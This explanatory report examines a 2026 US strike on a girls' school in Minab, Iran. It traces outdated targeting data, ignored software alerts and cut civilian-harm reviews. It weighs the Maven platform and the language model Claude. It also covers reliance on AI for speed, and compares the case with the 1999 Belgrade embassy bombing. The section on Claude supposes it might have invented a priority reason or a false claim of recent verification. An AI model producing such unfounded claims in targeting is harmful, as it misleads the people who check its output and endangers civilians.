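An American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged a comment about them. Bloomberg reported that the analyst used a system with no connection to the main database, so the comment never reached the people who developed targets. The 1997 report with the embassy's correct address didn't reach the people who developed targets either. In both cases, the government had information that could have corrected the record, but either nobody was responsible for moving it between systems or the people responsible didn't move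 it.

Recent imagery was another chance to catch the error. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint from The New York Times, says that intelligence officers are expected to verify older targeting data with imagery or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It adds that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the targeting data. Low priority had also left the address of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade uncorrected in 1999.

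The staff apparently used old pictures. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old and did not show the school. But a picture from about 2019 should have shown the walls and play markings that were visible in 2018. The picture may have been older than reported or not sharp enough. Or it may have shown the building without anyone recognising it as a school, in which case a newer picture might not have prevented the mistake. The imagery has not been published, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

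The software may also have given warnings. Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

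The last safeguard could have been a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine in recent years. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Hegseth's cuts had left fewer than 20 such staff across several Pentagon teams. The officials said there had also been a decision not to involve the group in planning, so the staff might have been left out even without the cuts. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether their review would have raised doubts about the site. That depends on which sources they would have used, since the main database listed the site as a Guard facility, but an internet search for its name or location might have turned up the school's website.

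### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials told Bloomberg that the demand for such an attack shortened the time for finalising targets, and that the Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.

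In earlier wars, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, much of this work took a few minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's review. That time excludes the stages handled by lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and Bloomberg's account does not include how long those took for the Minab site.

A longer target list leads to more mistakes even if every target receives the same care. Suppose one target in 1,000 is still wrong after all the checks. A list of 100 targets then has about a 10 per cent chance of including a mistake, and a list of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. The Pentagon reported 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks of the war, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site that summarised an article in The Atlantic. At the same error rate, about 13 of those targets would be wrong. If faster work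 raised the rate to two in 1,000, about 26 would be. The true rate is unknown because investigators have not publicly examined most of the strikes.

### What staff expected of Maven

The officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials did not explain why the staff expected this.

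It was reasonable to expect a program that combined more than 150 sources of data to warn users when those sources conflicted. But fusion software can put two sources on one map without comparing them, and it can't compare a record with a note in a system it isn't connected to. Users who expect warnings and receive none can make an error of omission by treating the lack of warnings as confirmation of the target.

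A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Palantir's reply addresses who had the duty to check, but not whether staff knew that the software was not checking. The company has an obvious interest in this distinction. Officials also have an interest in blaming a supplier or the budget cuts instead of their own reviews.

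Bloomberg's account, in which staff waited for warnings that Maven was not designed to give, is hard to reconcile with CNN's, in which warnings appeared and senior officers ignored them. Both could be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if they showed only the age of a record and staff expected Maven to detect contradictions too. Different people may also have seen different things. If no alert appeared, better software and clearer instructions might have prevented the strike. If officers dismissed alerts to save time, they would probably have dismissed additional ones too, and the remedy would be a rule that nobody may approve a target while its warning is unresolved.

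### Investigations and official responses

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Refuses to Endorse Trump Claim That Iran Bombed Girls' School* (2026) reports that Central Command declined to support his claim while the strike was under investigation. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the military, in its preliminary findings, held the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. Trump still told Fox News in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

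In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Bloomberg, the mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The Hindustan Times reports that the mission classed the crime as an indiscriminate attack and reached the same conclusion about another strike that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd. The finding is not binding, but prosecutors could use it later. The Defense Department declined to comment. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

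The mission's test is whether people did what was feasible, so a false database entry does not by itself excuse a strike. The planners' case is weaker because commercial satellite pictures showed the change for years and the school advertised itself online.

The Pentagon has been slow to publish its own investigation. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. According to Egypt Independent, an official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to look further into failures that went back years. On 19 May, the head of Central Command, Adm. Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In September, officials said it had been nearly complete for several months.

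In October, people familiar with the matter said advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon described the investigation as ongoing, as it still did in October. The Senate's draft contained similar language, and negotiators had not agreed on a final text.

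The elections took place on 3 November. On 22 November, 72news.ru reported that the causes of the strike had still not been officially named. Iran's Mehr News Agency, a partisan source, wrote that month that the Pentagon still described the matter as under investigation. Mehr also reported that Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, had introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth and blamed him for weakening the rules that protect civilians. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nearly everything known about the internal causes comes from anonymous officials.

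### Claude's role

Reports differ on what Claude, the language model in Maven at the time, did in the campaign. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer says Claude works with Maven but "does not directly create targets". Air Force Times and Forecast International differ similarly on its role in ranking targets.

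"Suggested" could mean that a language model ranked sites already in the database, summarised the record for each one, or proposed sites of its own. The United States had classified the site as a Guard facility for years, so a model that ranked or summarised existing records would have passed on the false entry without inventing anything. An accurate summary of that entry would pass a faithfulness test.

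No published evidence shows that a hallucination contributed to the strike, though one could have occurred. Claude's output could have included an invented reason for giving the site high priority, or a false claim that someone had recently verified it. To find out, investigators would need the text Claude produced about the site and the records it was given, neither of which has been published. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports the view that no language model was responsible, and that the cause was old data combined with a very fast, software-supported process. That is consistent with the published evidence, but examining the logs would provide stronger evidence.

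### Human error or AI

One explanation of the strike is that people failed to update a record and then failed to check it, and the software only passed on what they had entered. NDTV's *"Will Find You": Iran Threatens 2 US Officers Who "Ordered" Minab Attack* (2026) reports a similar view from a former CIA director, who said he believed that a human had made the decision with help from AI. The other explanation is that AI let the staff prepare targets faster than they could verify them and gave them a reason to skip the checks. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed heavy reliance on AI as one of several causes.

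These readings are largely compatible. The false record was necessary for the mistake, because a corrected entry would have removed the site from the list or marked it as protected. But the speed and trust described in the second reading may explain why nobody caught the mistake in time. Knowing whether a human made the final decision does not settle the matter, because a person with full authority over a decision can still base it on whatever a screen shows.

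The embassy bombing shows how much of this can happen without AI.

| | Belgrade, 1999 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False data | An estimated location that staff treated as certain, and an outdated embassy address | An outdated classification of the site |
| Correct information elsewhere | A 1997 intelligence report, the phone book | A 2019 analyst's note, the school's website |
| Why reviews failed | Databases shared the same errors, and nobody consulted people who knew the city | Reports describe old imagery, ignored alerts and no civilian-harm review |
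| Source of misplaced trust | A procedure that had worked many times | For some staff, Maven |
| Late warning by a person | An officer telephoned Naples | None reported |
| Scale | Many hundreds of targets in 78 days | More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours |

Misplaced trust, outdated entries, notes that never reached the right database and reviews that relied on poor data all predate AI. A Pentagon official involved in the Minab investigation said that the military had been confident in its intelligence and had learned not to be too sure, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. The same lesson applied in 1999. AI may have changed where people placed their trust. Officers in 1999 trusted colleagues who could have explained their method if asked, while some at Minab trusted a program to perform a check that its supplier says it was never meant to perform.

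The clearest difference is speed, which AI only partly explains. NATO struck many hundreds of targets over 78 days, or roughly ten to 15 a day if the total was around 1,000. The attack on Iran began with more than 1,000 in one day because the administration asked for an overwhelming assault. Maven helped staff meet that demand. Klare reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Without Maven, commanders might have chosen fewer targets, hired more staff or accepted even less checking.

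A shorter target list would not necessarily have spared the school. The Guard's navy was a high priority, so the Minab site might have been even on a list of 100. A shorter list would have helped mainly if the staff had used the extra time to take a new picture of each site or search for it in other systems. They might well have spent that time reviewing the same old record. This is the strongest argument for blaming the data, but the available reports don't contain enough evidence to settle it.

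Speed may also have removed an informal safeguard, the chance that someone outside the targeting staff hears of a target and recognises a mistake. The officer who questioned the target in Belgrade learned of it by chance through colleagues and compared it with something he remembered. When software prepares a list in minutes, fewer outsiders may see each nomination. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 might have recognised the site on a list, but there is no published report that anyone showed the list to that analyst. The link between speed and this safeguard is an inference from two cases, and the officer in Belgrade failed to stop the strike.

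### Palantir's new checks

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and for facts that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these checks had already caught some anomalies. The person did not say how many targets the checks had examined, how many errors they had missed or how many false alarms they had raised, so their value is unknown.

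Their value will depend largely on which sources they can use. A program that only rereads the main database will find the same entry as the first review. If it can also search analysts' notes, recent satellite pictures and public websites, it may find a contradiction that a busy reviewer would not have had time to look for. A language model could help because it can recognise that an analyst's remark about a new wall and a football pitch conflicts with the label "naval facility", even though the two share no words. But it could also invent a contradiction or explain away a real one, so a person would have to read the sources it cites.

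The Pentagon could test the new checks on a copy of the database as it stood before the strike, adding other sites whose use has changed since their records were last updated, and count how many the program flags. The 2019 note should be in the test material only if Maven can now search the system that held it. A commander would also need to decide in advance who may dismiss a flag and what evidence that person must record. By CNN's account, people received alerts before the Minab strike and chose not to act on them. In Belgrade, the doubts never reached anyone who could stop the strike.
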